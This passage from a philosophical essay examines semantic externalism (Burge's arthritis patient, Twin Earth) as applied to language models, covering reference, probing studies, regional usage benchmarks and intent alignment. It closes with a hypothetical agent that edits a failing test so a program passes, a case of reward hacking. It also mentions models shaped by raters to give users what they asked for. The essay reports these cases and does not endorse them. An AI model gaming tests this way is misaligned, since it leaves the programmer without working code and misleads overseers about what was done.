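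Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, points out that such differences are common, since many people would apply almost any word slightly differently in marginal cases. Someone who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" most plausibly has an incomplete grasp of the concept of a sofa, rather than a complete grasp of a different concept. If every such difference produced a new concept, people would seldom share a belief or disagree about one. Sawyer adds that Burge never offered the thought experiment as a deductive proof. The internalist's interpretation is consistent, but it requires reinterpreting much of what people say.

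The proposal about words explains the correction better, since the patient can admit that he misused a word. But he came to the doctor because he was worried about his leg. He may well have a false belief about the word in addition to his belief about the disease.

Crane's point about dispositions is harder to dismiss, because the thought experiment stipulates that the patient has the same dispositions in both communities. But one of these is a readiness to accept correction from doctors, and doctors in the two communities would correct him differently. Similarly, two drivers who both resolve to obey the local speed limit may have to drive at different speeds because they live in different towns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* also explains the patient's belief partly by his willingness to let experts in his own community correct him.

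Burge conceded that a person who incompletely understands a notion also has some other content that more or less captures that understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* uses this concession against him. If the patient has such a content anyway, why credit him with beliefs about arthritis too? *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* finds Burge's response unconvincing and offers a better one. The patient thinks his understanding is only partial. If his concept were tharthritis, his understanding would be complete, so that concept doesn't match what he has in mind.

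In 1993 Burge distinguished a concept from a thinker's *conception* of it, which *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is* (2020) describes as roughly what the thinker can spell out about it. On this distinction, the patient has the concept of arthritis but a mistaken conception of it. This is a natural way to describe someone who is wrong about a disease, and it lets the internalist attribute whatever is the same in the two patients to their conceptions.

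Philosophers disagree about how widely the argument is accepted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that few now deny its conclusion, but Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, found no consensus and cited a 2009 survey in which just over half of philosophers called themselves externalists. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks the example falls far short of showing what either side has taken it to show. But both sides can agree that the patient uses a public word and accepts the doctor's correction, and much of what follows about requests relies only on these two points.

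### "The arthritis in my thigh"

Suppose a user with the patient's beliefs asks a model to list foods that help "the arthritis in my thigh". The word "arthritis" refers to inflammation of the joints, which doesn't occur in the middle of a thigh, so the whole phrase refers to nothing. The user still means to refer to something real, namely whatever is causing the ache. Speaker's reference can succeed here even though semantic reference fails, much as someone who mistakes Jones for Smith can still be talking about Jones.

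The user *believes* that arthritis has spread to the thigh, and presumably that diet can help. The user *wants* a list of foods, but probably only to make the thigh hurt less. A good list of foods for arthritis would match the wording but might not ease the pain. If the pain comes from a blood clot, the list could do harm by delaying treatment.

How the user would respond to being corrected is a separate question, and people who typed the same request could respond differently. Burge's patient would ask what is wrong with his thigh. Another person might say that the name doesn't matter and ask again for foods that ease the ache. A third might explain that a doctor found arthritis in the hip, which can cause thigh pain, so only the description of the location was imprecise.

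A user might also refuse to accept correction. In a later thought experiment by Burge, which Sawyer discusses, a man knows what everyone says about sofas but comes to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects and would collapse if people sat on them. He proposes sensible tests of his theory. He understands the word, so reading him a dictionary definition wouldn't address his doubt. Similarly, a medical researcher who suspects that arthritis can start outside the joints has a theory about the disease, and that theory needs evidence.

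Moving the user to the other community shows which parts of the request depend on how people there use the word.

| | Our community | The community with the wider word |
|---|---|---|
| What "arthritis" refers to | Inflammation of the joints | Tharthritis, which can occur outside the joints |
| What the user believes about the thigh | Something false about arthritis | Something about tharthritis, which may be true |
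| What the user wants | A less painful thigh, by way of foods that help arthritis | A less painful thigh, by way of foods that help tharthritis |
| What the user says after seeing a doctor | "Then what's wrong with my thigh?" | Perhaps "So which foods should I eat?" |

The wish for a less painful thigh is the same in both columns, but the content of the belief and of the plan for acting on that wish depends on the community. This difference affects what a good reply would be, because the request contains a mistake in our community and may contain none in the other. The user's understanding and wording are the same in both, so neither can determine which reply is right. A model would have to get the answer from what it has learned about how the user's community uses "arthritis".

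### What "encode" might mean

Someone who claims that a model encodes the content of this request could mean any of these:

- *Inherited reference*: the word "arthritis" in the model's reply stands for arthritis because of the word's history.
- *Discriminating information*: the model's internal states differ depending on whether a text is about arthritis or about something else, such as tharthritis or a strained muscle.
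- *Correct use*: this information leads the model to act appropriately, for example by telling the user that arthritis affects joints and asking where exactly it hurts.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue only for inherited reference, which a system can have with very little else. For example, a bigram model, which looks only at the previous word, might print "arthritis" after "rheumatoid". An externalist can say that the model's word refers to arthritis, but nothing in the model connects the disease with joints.

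A model can also have the information and fail to use it. Its internal activity might reliably distinguish joint ailments from muscle ailments, so that researchers could detect the difference, while its reply only lists oily fish and olive oil. Perhaps it replies this way because raters rewarded it for giving people what they asked for.

More exactly, a model's state carries information about what a word refers to if learning that state should change your odds on what that is. Suppose you are told that a model learned from the text of one of the two arthritis communities, and you think each equally likely. If you then find that the model treats "arthritis of the thigh" as a mistake, you should think it more likely that the model learned from ours.

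This works because the two communities write different things. Their dictionaries define "arthritis" differently, their doctors give patients different answers, and a model can learn from such differences. In Putnam's Twin Earth story, the difference is in the liquid in the lakes, which is XYZ instead of H₂O. Speaks writes that what the speakers mean in Putnam's example depends on the physical make-up of things around them, while what the patients believe in Burge's depends on social facts about the meanings of words. Burge recognised both kinds of dependence in *Other Bodies*, where he wrote that a person's mental states depend on the physical environment or on how the person's fellows specify its nature.

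### Two corpora with the same text

Suppose developers on Earth train a model only on text that people wrote up to 1750, and developers on Twin Earth do the same with their own planet's text, which matches Earth's letter for letter. The text stops at 1750 because chemists on the two planets later wrote different things about what they called "water", and a model could have learned from the difference. If the developers also use the same kind of network, the same random starting weights and the same order of text, the two models will be identical. But if Putnam is right about 1750, "water" refers to H₂O when the Earth model prints it and to XYZ when the Twin Earth model does. So if both print "There is water in the jug" about a jug of XYZ, the Earth model's sentence is false and the Twin Earth model's is true.

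Nothing inside either model indicates which liquid its word refers to. The trained weights W depend only on the text and on the developers' choices, and these are the same on both planets. So W is just as probable if the word refers to H₂O as it is if the word refers to XYZ, and Bayes' rule gives

P(H₂O | W) / P(XYZ | W) = [P(W | H₂O) / P(W | XYZ)] × [P(H₂O) / P(XYZ)] = P(H₂O) / P(XYZ).

Someone who began with even odds would still have them after inspecting every weight. Watching the models run wouldn't help either, because they compute everything from their weights and the prompt, and would respond to the same prompt in the same way. Inherited reference therefore doesn't entail discriminating information.

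Donald Davidson's sunburn example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain externalism in general, helps explain this. A patch of red skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it. A lamp could produce an identical patch, and a doctor who examined only the skin could not tell which was the sunburn. The sunburn is still on the skin, even though the cause that makes it sunburn is elsewhere. Likewise, what a model's word refers to can depend on where its training text came from, even if that origin leaves no trace in the model.

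Hattiangadi and Schoubye used a similar example, in which the same strings had other meanings, to argue that models aren't sensitive to meaning. The two corpora show only that a model can be insensitive to a difference in what its word refers to. They don't settle whether the word refers at all.

Some philosophers doubt that "water" referred to different liquids on the two planets in 1750. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eddy Zemach questioned whether pointing at the stuff in a lake could have singled out H₂O before modern chemistry, and D. H. Mellor objected that people choose specimens to fit what they already know about a kind, so the specimens can't fix the word's use. If "water" applied to both liquids on both planets in 1750, the two models' words don't differ in reference.

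Using a name as the example avoids this dispute. Twin Earth could have its own Peano, a different man who lived the same sort of life and wrote the same books. If the two communities write the same things about their respective Peanos, the two models will again be identical, but their uses of "Peano" will refer to different men. Someone who rejects everything Putnam said about the hidden structure of liquids can still agree that people on Earth who use the name aren't talking about the man on Twin Earth.

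### Distinctions that nobody needs to make

A defender of models can point out that people on Earth in 1750 had the same limitation. Nothing in their heads distinguished H₂O from XYZ, yet they thought about water, asked for it and got it. Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel, and the user can't tell arthritis from tharthritis. Burge regards this as normal for humans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later, more general version of the argument, which starts from the fact that people can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. If encoding a content required telling it apart from every possible alternative, no human would encode the content of an ordinary thought about water.

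A more reasonable test is whether a system can tell a thing apart from the alternatives that might actually occur. A car's fuel gauge would read half full if the tank were half full of water, but drivers can still use it to check how much petrol is left, because people don't put water in their tanks. Similarly, no lake on Earth contains XYZ, so a model that distinguishes water from gin and from acid makes the distinctions its users are likely to need. Two identical models on the two planets would both give sound advice about watering beans.

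Some alternatives are less remote, as philosophers found when they debated whether people can know their own thoughts if externalism is true. Paul Boghossian imagined someone who unknowingly moves from Earth to Twin Earth and can't say whether their thoughts are now about water or the other liquid. Some externalists replied that such a switch isn't a relevant possibility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Ludlow answered that relevant cases of switching are easy to devise.

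Such cases are common for language models, because people from many communities type into the same system. Suppose a user asks how many gallons it takes to fill a 100-litre aquarium. The answer is 26.4 in American gallons and 22.0 in imperial ones. The training text describes both, so a model can easily carry information that distinguishes them, but it may lack information about which one *this* user's word refers to. Asking the user would settle the matter, whereas in 1750 nobody could have answered a question that distinguished H₂O from XYZ.

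Words can also change after a model's training text ends. Sawyer discusses an objection by Åsa Wikforss, who suggested that the other community in Burge's story could be our own future community, after medical discoveries lead experts to conclude that arthritis affects ligaments too. The two communities might then have different theories of the same disease, and the patient's concept could be the same in both. Sawyer replies that Burge stipulates that "arthritis" applies only to joints, so the objection shows at most that the patient's doctors might not *know* whether he or they are mistaken.

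That is a fair defence of the thought experiment, but the possibility Wikforss describes could arise in practice for a model. If doctors revised their account of arthritis after a model's training text ended, a user who mentioned arthritis in the thigh might be right, and the model would "correct" the user with an outdated definition. Unlike in the two-corpora example, the missing information is in print, and a model that can search recent medical pages could find it.

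How much a system needs to be able to tell apart also depends on what people rely on it for. Burge's patient can have beliefs about arthritis without knowing that it occurs only in joints, partly because there are doctors who do know. Two patients who both think that arthritis can occur in the thigh can talk about it without either of them discovering the mistake. Someone who asks a model about arthritis is consulting it as they might consult a doctor, and a doctor who knew no more than the patient would be little use, even if her word "arthritis" always referred to the right disease.

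## What do experiments show about how well models follow community usage?

Experiments can test whether a model has information about how people use "arthritis", and whether it acts on that information when a user misapplies the word. They can't show by themselves that the model's word refers to anything, because a model trained on ant trails that happened to match human writing letter for letter would give the same results. Failing the tests wouldn't show that a model's words don't refer either, as the bigram model illustrates. The experiments are therefore evidence about discriminating information and correct use, and the case for inherited reference still rests on the history of the words.

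### Directions, places and stars

One way to test whether a model has information about the world is to check whether it arranges words as the things they name are arranged. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) represented small worlds as grids of 0s with a single 1, and labelled each with a compass direction, such as "northeast" when the 1 was in the top right corner. They put 20 labelled grids in a prompt and asked the model to label a new one. GPT-3's first answer was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing among the eight directions. Four smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing.

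GPT-3 might have memorised similar grids from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the labels, for example using "north" for east and turning all the other directions to match. GPT-3 still got 46 per cent right. When they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations between them, its score fell to 18 per cent. GPT-3 evidently had information about how the directions relate to one another. But its success in the rotated worlds also shows that those relations don't determine which direction "north" refers to, because they would be the same in a community that used "north" for east. An externalist can say that the word's history determines what it refers to.

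Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Meta's Llama-2 models. They then trained a probe to predict each place's coordinates, or each person's year of death, from the model's internal activity. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On names it had not seen in training, the probe reached 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death with the largest model. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the basic ingredients of a world model.

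Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained the same kind of probe on several representations of the same names and found that much simpler representations support much of the same decoding. A static word vector, for example, is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with, and no network processes the name.

| What the probe reads | R² for latitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death | Median error for years |
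|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the static vectors for the words in the name (GloVe) | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static vector for the right Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Activity in Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Activity in Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, so the words used around a place's name indicate its country. A predictor given only each place's country would reach an R² of 0.96 for latitude. Some clues have little to do with geography. For instance, names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". When Barenholtz held out a whole continent from the probe's training, the probe's predictions for places there were worse than guessing those places' average location,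 whichever representation it used.

This is a serious objection to the idea that the probes have uncovered a map. It is a weaker objection to the claim that models carry information about what words stand for, because a community's usage would show up in exactly these associations. If we can tell from a vector for "Lyon" that Lyon is in France, the vector carries information about Lyon, however it came to do so. The static vectors for Wikipedia articles also had a large advantage, since Barenholtz had already matched each name to the right place or person. The language models had to identify the place or person from the name, as a model must to continue the right chain of usage.

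In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) also use the statistics of text to explain why models represent the months of the year on something like a circle.

Models' use of colour words can be compared with human perception through CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared three early models' representations of colours with CIELAB, and Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the two structures corresponded. Newer results are less encouraging. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, scored the match from 0 to 1 at every layer. In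 samples of 122 English colour descriptions, the five text-only models had best scores between 0.20 and 0.26, and their scores fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Three of the five did best at layer 0, before the model processes context, which suggests that the match comes mainly from the words' general associations.

The models did carry coarser information about colour. A probe on the sixth layer of Mistral-7B could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", also matched human perception three to four times better than those like "dull teal". Loyola and colleagues say that the match with perception predicts how well probes do on colour tasks, but only 12.5 per cent of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant, so the evidence for this is rather weak. A poor match also wouldn't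 prevent "teal" from referring to teal. Someone blind from birth may have little idea how teal looks but can still ask whether the curtains are teal.

A model can also contain a clear map without relying on it. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models unfinished sentences such as "in the night sky X is not far from", with 188 stars, constellations and other objects in place of X. They predicted each object's position in the sky using a probe trained on all the others. In six of the models, the probe's highest R² across layers was between 0.65 and 0.85, and its lowest median error was between 12 and 21 degrees, about the radius of a constellation or a little more. When the sentences were about other things, such as an object's age or who discovered it, the map almost disappeared from the main components of the models' activity.

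The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose internal activity revealed much less about the sky. Yet when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it for coordinates and let it reason first, it placed more than 70 per cent of the objects within one degree, much like the other models. A probe can therefore miss information that a model has. The models with a clear map answer far more accurately than the map would allow, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the map is for.

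### From information to use

Probing can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use by changing a model's internal activity and seeing whether its output changes. Rhee thinks such interventions provide the best evidence that models have a derivative kind of reference. On Rhee's account, people refer to something through a *referential profile*, which includes the ways they describe it, tell it apart from other things and correct one another about it. Writing preserves traces of these profiles, and training turns the traces into numbers.

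This might work as follows for the two cities called Paris. Suppose that after "Paris," a model gives "France" a probability of 0.7 and "Texas" a probability of 0.1, but the next word in the training text is "Texas". The gradient of the training error with respect to each word's score is that word's probability, minus 1 if the word came next.

- For "France", the gradient is 0.7.
- For "Texas", it is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9.

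Training moves each score against its gradient, so it lowers the score for "France" and raises the score for "Texas" in contexts like this one. Over many texts, the model learns to distinguish contexts where people write about one city from contexts where they write about the other.

Rhee reinterprets earlier experiments and offers no new ones. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet linked with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model's replies shifted towards the bridge. Dai and colleagues had already identified neurons in BERT that helped it complete sentences about particular facts, and explored using them to change or erase those facts in the model.

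These results show more than probing does. Barenholtz, who is sceptical about what probes show, agrees that static vectors can't account for the effects of interventions. But the results show that a model uses its information, not that it uses it correctly, and a model that steers unrelated conversations towards a bridge is using it badly. Rhee also emphasises that a model which has printed "Golden Gate" gives a high probability to "Bridge" as the next word, but a bigram model would probably do the same after "Gate". And, as with the two Peanos, the pattern would be the same for a duplicate of our bridge on Twin Earth. Rhee can accept this, having traced the reference to human practice and called the evidence from models' internals indirect.

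### Whose "boot"?

A language model can answer questions about cars correctly and still misinterpret a Londoner who has left something in the boot. To follow the Londoner's usage, it must have learned the British sense of "boot", a car's luggage compartment, and must recognise when a speaker is using that sense.

Chinese is a good language for testing this because its written vocabulary varies from place to place. For *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), annotators from five places wrote 2,607 multiple-choice questions about local expressions, and three linguists checked them. A question could have several right answers, and a model got credit only if it picked all of them and no others. The table gives the percentage of questions that models answered correctly.

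| Where the expression comes from | Average of 11 models | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9 | 81.9 | 77.6 | 83.4 |
| Mainland China | 58.1 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
| Malaysia | 54.2 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| Hong Kong | 39.4 | 80.8 | 61.5 | 81.5 |
| Singapore | 31.5 | 42.7 | 57.7 | 79.5 |

The averages understate how well the best models did, because they include small models such as Gemma-7B, which never scored above 21 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as people on expressions from Hong Kong. But no model came near people on expressions from Singapore, and even SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia, scored only 36.9 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are probably out of date, though the differences between regions may well persist.

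A model that answers wrongly may lack the information, or it may have the information and not use it. To investigate this, Zheng and colleagues told five of the models to answer as an expert on the region. Accuracy rose in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and region, by an average of nearly four points for Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore. The instruction contained no facts about local words, so the models probably had some information they weren't using. But four points is a small part of the gap with people, and Zheng and colleagues caution that some of the gain could have other causes, such as answers in a format that was easier to score. They also found that models often paid attention to the local expression and still misinterpreted it. The questions cover politeness and social conventions as well as vocabulary, so the scores don't measure only knowledge of what words stand for.

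Spanish shows a similar imbalance. Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *It's the same but not the same*, tested nine models on the grammar and vocabulary of seven varieties, and all nine were best at identifying the Spanish of Spain. Only GPT-4o could recognise the variation across the language as a whole. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) treats ten models as informants in a dialect survey, asking them which words people in a particular country use. This is a good way to find out what information a model has, but users rarely mention their country when they ask a question.

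What models do when nobody names a country is the subject of Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*. They put 44 questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", to 32 models in 12 languages. The right answer depends on where the user is, and the language is the only clue. To measure how far models favour American answers in the other 11 languages, they calculated

bias = (share of replies that include the American answer) − (share expected from the countries where people speak the language).

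The second term corrects for cases where the American answer is also right for another country. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian isn't necessarily using the American figure. On average, the American answer was right in 26 per cent of cases but appeared in 50 per cent of replies, which gives a bias of 0.24. The bias of individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

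When several countries shared a language, models tended to favour the more populous ones and Western ones. In English they gave too much weight to the United States and too little to South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. Some of this is reasonable, since a system that has to guess where an English speaker lives will be right more often if it guesses a large country, though it will always be wrong about speakers from smaller ones. But models also gave American answers to questions in Indonesian, which the size of the American population doesn't explain.

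Post-training made the American bias stronger, though it reduced the bias between countries that share a language. This suggests that post-training may shift which humans' usage a model continues, which is relevant to Koch's argument. The evidence is indirect because Mor-Lan and colleagues tested models on facts rather than meanings. "Legal drinking age" means the same thing in Jakarta and Chicago, but users in the two cities have different places in mind. The results therefore bear on whether models correctly use information about the user's situation.

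One likely source of models' American default is their training text. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in collections of training text. American forms were more common in all six collections used for initial training and in all 21 used for post-training. Even in Wikipedia, they made up 73 per cent of the spellings and 61 per cent of the vocabulary that differ between the two varieties. American forms made up 76 per cent across the post-training collections and 87 per cent in one group of safety data. Models also write American English unless told otherwise, and asking for British English doesn't always change this.

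These counts measure which forms a model produces more often, so they are weak evidence of what it understands. A model might write "trunk" to the Londoner and still understand what she means by "boot". A better test would give models sentences in which a shared word has different senses in the two countries, such as "He plays football for his school", and include a clue like "Manchester" or "Ohio" elsewhere in the conversation. If a model's reply changed with the clue, that would be evidence of both discriminating information and correct use.

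None of these studies tests the specialist senses of legal or medical words. Such a test would need to distinguish two kinds of case. Doctors call a pain "acute" if it came on recently and suddenly, while many patients use the word for any severe pain. The patients aren't making a mistake, because "acute" has that sense in ordinary English, and a model that corrected them would be wrong about what they said. But ordinary speakers have no established sense of their own for "arthritis" and rely on doctors for its meaning. A model that always chose the expert's sense would do well on "arthritis" and badly on "acute", so a test with only one kind of case would be misleading.

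### Would a model defer?

A model that follows experts' usage because it is common in the training text may not be deferring to experts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, present a view, citing Butlin, that models show appropriate deference simply because training adjusts their use of words to fit human usage. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this is too weak to count as deference because, as Kripke holds, a speaker must intend to defer.

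If deference only requires learning from a community's text, every language model defers and there is nothing left to test. But speakers who defer also typically keep a word's public meaning when someone else gets it wrong, and change their own use when they discover that experts use the word differently. An experiment could test whether models do the same, whatever the result would imply about their intentions.

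Few experiments, if any, seem to test directly how well models follow community usage. Cappelen and Dever's ChatGPT example, in which the model accepted a correction about who wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, comes from a single conversation. A model that agreed with everything its users said would also have accepted the correction, even if it had been false.

A proper test could start with a hundred words like "arthritis", each with one public meaning that many laypeople get slightly wrong. For each word, researchers would write a practical request, such as "List foods that help with arthritis", and place it in four different conversations.

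| What the conversation contains | Result that would suggest deference | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The user applies the word to something it doesn't cover | The model keeps the public meaning, and points out the mistake if it matters | The model goes along with the mistake |
| The user says they will use the word in a special sense | The model uses the word that way with this user | The model carries the special sense over to other people's uses |
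| A new guideline from a medical association widens the word's definition | The model adopts the wider meaning | The model keeps the old meaning |
| An anonymous post proposes the same change | The model keeps the public meaning | The model adopts the wider meaning |

A model can adopt a user's special sense and still defer to the community, because the user has openly introduced a new use, as the woman did when she named her aardvark "Napoleon". The patient with the painful thigh is trying to use "arthritis" as doctors do, so he hasn't introduced a new use.

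The comparison between the guideline and the anonymous post matters most. If a model adopts the wider meaning in 80 of the 100 cases after the guideline and in 75 after the post, it is mostly following whatever it read last. If the figures are 80 and 10, it is giving weight to the people whose usage the community follows. The researchers would have to invent the guidelines, so that the model couldn't have learned the new definition in training, and write both documents in the same style, so that it couldn't respond to style alone.

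Experiments should also score the help a model gives, not just its definition of the word. A model could define arthritis correctly and still recommend oily fish for "arthritis" in the thigh, and a vocabulary quiz would not detect that mistake.

A model that reliably followed experts would show the kind of behaviour that Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect from an implicit intention, but they could still deny that the model has the concept behind that behaviour. If a model didn't follow experts, that wouldn't show that its words fail to refer, since a person who refuses to believe any doctor can still be talking about arthritis.

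### Requests with something missing

The drinking-age question is also underspecified, and models' replies to such questions give some idea of how they handle missing information. Mor-Lan and colleagues used another model to sort the replies. On average, the tested models gave a correct local answer and added the American one without being asked in 17.5 per cent of replies. They favoured the option that matched the American answer when several were valid in 8.7 per cent, and replaced the local answer with the American one in 6.5 per cent.

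Some of these outcomes are worse than others. If a user asks for the emergency phone number, a reply that gives the local number and adds that the American one is 911 may be what a traveller needs. Replies that give only the American number are failures. They show that a model can write fluent Indonesian and still not use the language, the most obvious clue, to infer where its user lives.

A person would often ask which country the user meant. Mor-Lan and colleagues recorded which answers a reply contained and whether it drew a contrast with the United States, but not whether it asked a question. Their figures still give a rough upper limit on how often models only asked. In 18.2 per cent of the replies from models with post-training, the sorting model found neither a correct local answer nor the American one. This group would include replies that only asked where the user was, along with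 refusals and ordinary mistakes. So fewer than one in five replies from these models, and perhaps far fewer, asked for the country instead of answering.

Misworded requests are a harder problem than incomplete ones. A user who asks about the drinking age without saying where will recognize the omission as soon as the model asks, but a user who writes "the arthritis in my thigh" doesn't know that anything is wrong. To ask a useful question, the model would first have to notice that the public meaning of "arthritis" doesn't fit the rest of the request. Such a question would therefore be evidence that the model has discriminating information and uses the word correctly.

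Researchers could measure how well a model follows community usage by giving it three versions of each request. In the first, the word fits the description, as in "the arthritis in my knee". In the second, it doesn't, as in "the arthritis in my thigh". In the third, the user also explains the misfit, for instance by saying that a doctor found arthritis in the hip and that the pain spreads down the leg. A model that follows community usage should question the second version much more often than the other two. The other two are needed because a model that questioned every request would catch every mistake, but nobody would want to use it.

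## Does inherited reference make it easier to build AI that does what its user intends?

A model that asks the patient where his thigh hurts is closer to doing what he wants than one that lists oily fish. Researchers call the aim of building AI that tries to do what people want intent alignment. Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". A stereotypical failure would be a system that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, because the definition is about what it is trying to do. If a Londoner complains of a leaking boot, meaning the trunk of her car, and a model recommends a cobbler, the model has misunderstood her but may still be intent aligned.

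### Why one person looks easier than everybody

Anyone who wants to give AI human values has to decide whose values to use. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that because people's moral beliefs vary so much, theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their differences, rather than for the true moral theory. Intent alignment seems to avoid this search, because the system only has to do what its user intends. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single operator. It adds that one person's intentions can be misinformed or unethical, so following them may be only an intermediate step.

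Following an instruction literally can defeat its purpose, as when King Midas got his wish and everything he touched turned to gold. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd proposes that AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, should do what people mean and check with them first. Herd compares such a system to a good employee who, when first asked for a set of reports, confirms which reports to prepare, where the figures will come from and when the work will be ready. The employee also asks before acting on a wish the boss hasn't expressed, such as arranging a holiday, even when certain that the boss wants one deep down.

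A system like this has to learn what people tend to mean by what they say, but nobody has to settle ethics before turning it on. Herd estimated that language models already understood people's meaning more than 90 per cent of the time. A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd thought the approach was harder than it had seemed, but still probably easier than aligning AI with human values.

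The reply is that a model of one person's intentions already has to be partly a model of the community. If Burge is right, what the patient asks for depends on how doctors use "arthritis". People also leave much of what they want unstated, because they expect others to fill it in the usual way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions to contracts. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The agreement doesn't mention rotten peas, but neither party thinks the buyer would have to pay for them.

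A mover whose contract mentions only boxes will still walk around a vase in the way, because the mover relies on laws and customs that the contract leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase and knock it over. Gabriel suggests that grasping the intention behind an instruction may take a complete model of human language, culture and practices.

*Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) goes further and argues that intent alignment, done properly, turns into full value alignment. An instruction such as "Optimize this processor" leaves open how far to go and what to sacrifice. To always settle such questions as its developers would want, a system would need to know nearly everything they value. Herd answered that intent alignment only has to cover what somebody wants in the short term. This helps, since a person who wants a faster processor by Friday has a fairly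 definite aim. A system can also know a community's values without holding them, just as a visitor can take off her shoes at a mosque without being a believer. So the original argument shows that intent alignment requires a model of the community, but not that the system must share its values.

### The argument from inheritance

A defender of inherited reference can answer that developers get much of this model without extra work:

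1. When a user types "arthritis" and a model prints it, both words refer to the same disease, because both continue the same community's usage.
2. A large part of what the community contributes to the user's request is what the words refer to. The model took its words from text in which people were already using them that way, so the community's contribution comes with the training text.
3. Someone building a model that does what its user intends therefore doesn't have to supply this contribution separately. It adds no burden to the work of modelling the user.

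The conclusion could mean that the burden is light. Luke came to refer to Peano by reading one false sentence, without needing a model of how logicians talk. It could also mean that the burden was heavy, but that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has already met it. To predict trillions of words, a network had to learn a lot about how people use "arthritis" and how movers treat vases, whether or not anyone planned to build an obedient assistant with it.

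If the burden is light, developers have nothing to check. If pretraining has already carried it, they should check how well pretraining worked for the particular word and community. The models' poor scores on expressions from Singapore suggest that the results are uneven. The reading on which the burden is light is hard to defend as a claim about carrying out requests. To help the patient, a model needs information about how people use "arthritis", and a bigram model has almost none, even if its word "arthritis" refers to the disease.

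Inherited reference may still help with alignment. Cappelen and Dever argue that we have to settle whether an AI's contents are alien before we can think about aligning it. If a model's words refer as ours do, its promise not to injure anyone is at least about injury, and we can find out if it breaks that promise. This answers only part of their worry, because the states that guide the model's actions could have alien contents even if its words have their public meanings.

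### Felling the wrong trees

An AI agent can use a word with the same reference as its user and still be unable to identify the things it refers to. Suppose a landowner asks an agent to have the elms in a wood felled and the beeches left alone. Like Putnam's speaker, the landowner can't tell an elm from a beech, but "elm" refers to elms in both the request and the agent's order to the contractor. If the agent can't tell the trees apart in the landowner's photographs either, it may mark the beeches for felling.

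The defender's best reply is that the text a model learned "elm" from also describes the trees. People have written that elm leaves are usually lopsided at the base and that beeches have smooth grey bark, and many current models can compare such descriptions with a photograph. A model that is still unsure can consult a forester. The shared referent matters here too, because it determines what counts as a mistake. The landowner couldn't have pointed out an elm, but still wanted the elms felled, not whichever trees the agent took for elms.

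This argument is convincing for elms, which botanists have described at length, but less so for a term that only one workshop uses. It relies on what people have written about elms, so it supports the claim that the model learned what it needed during pretraining, not the claim that it had little to learn.

### Understanding a request without carrying it out

A programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent changes the test so that the program passes. If its training rewarded it for passing tests, the agent might do this even if it could explain exactly what the programmer wanted.

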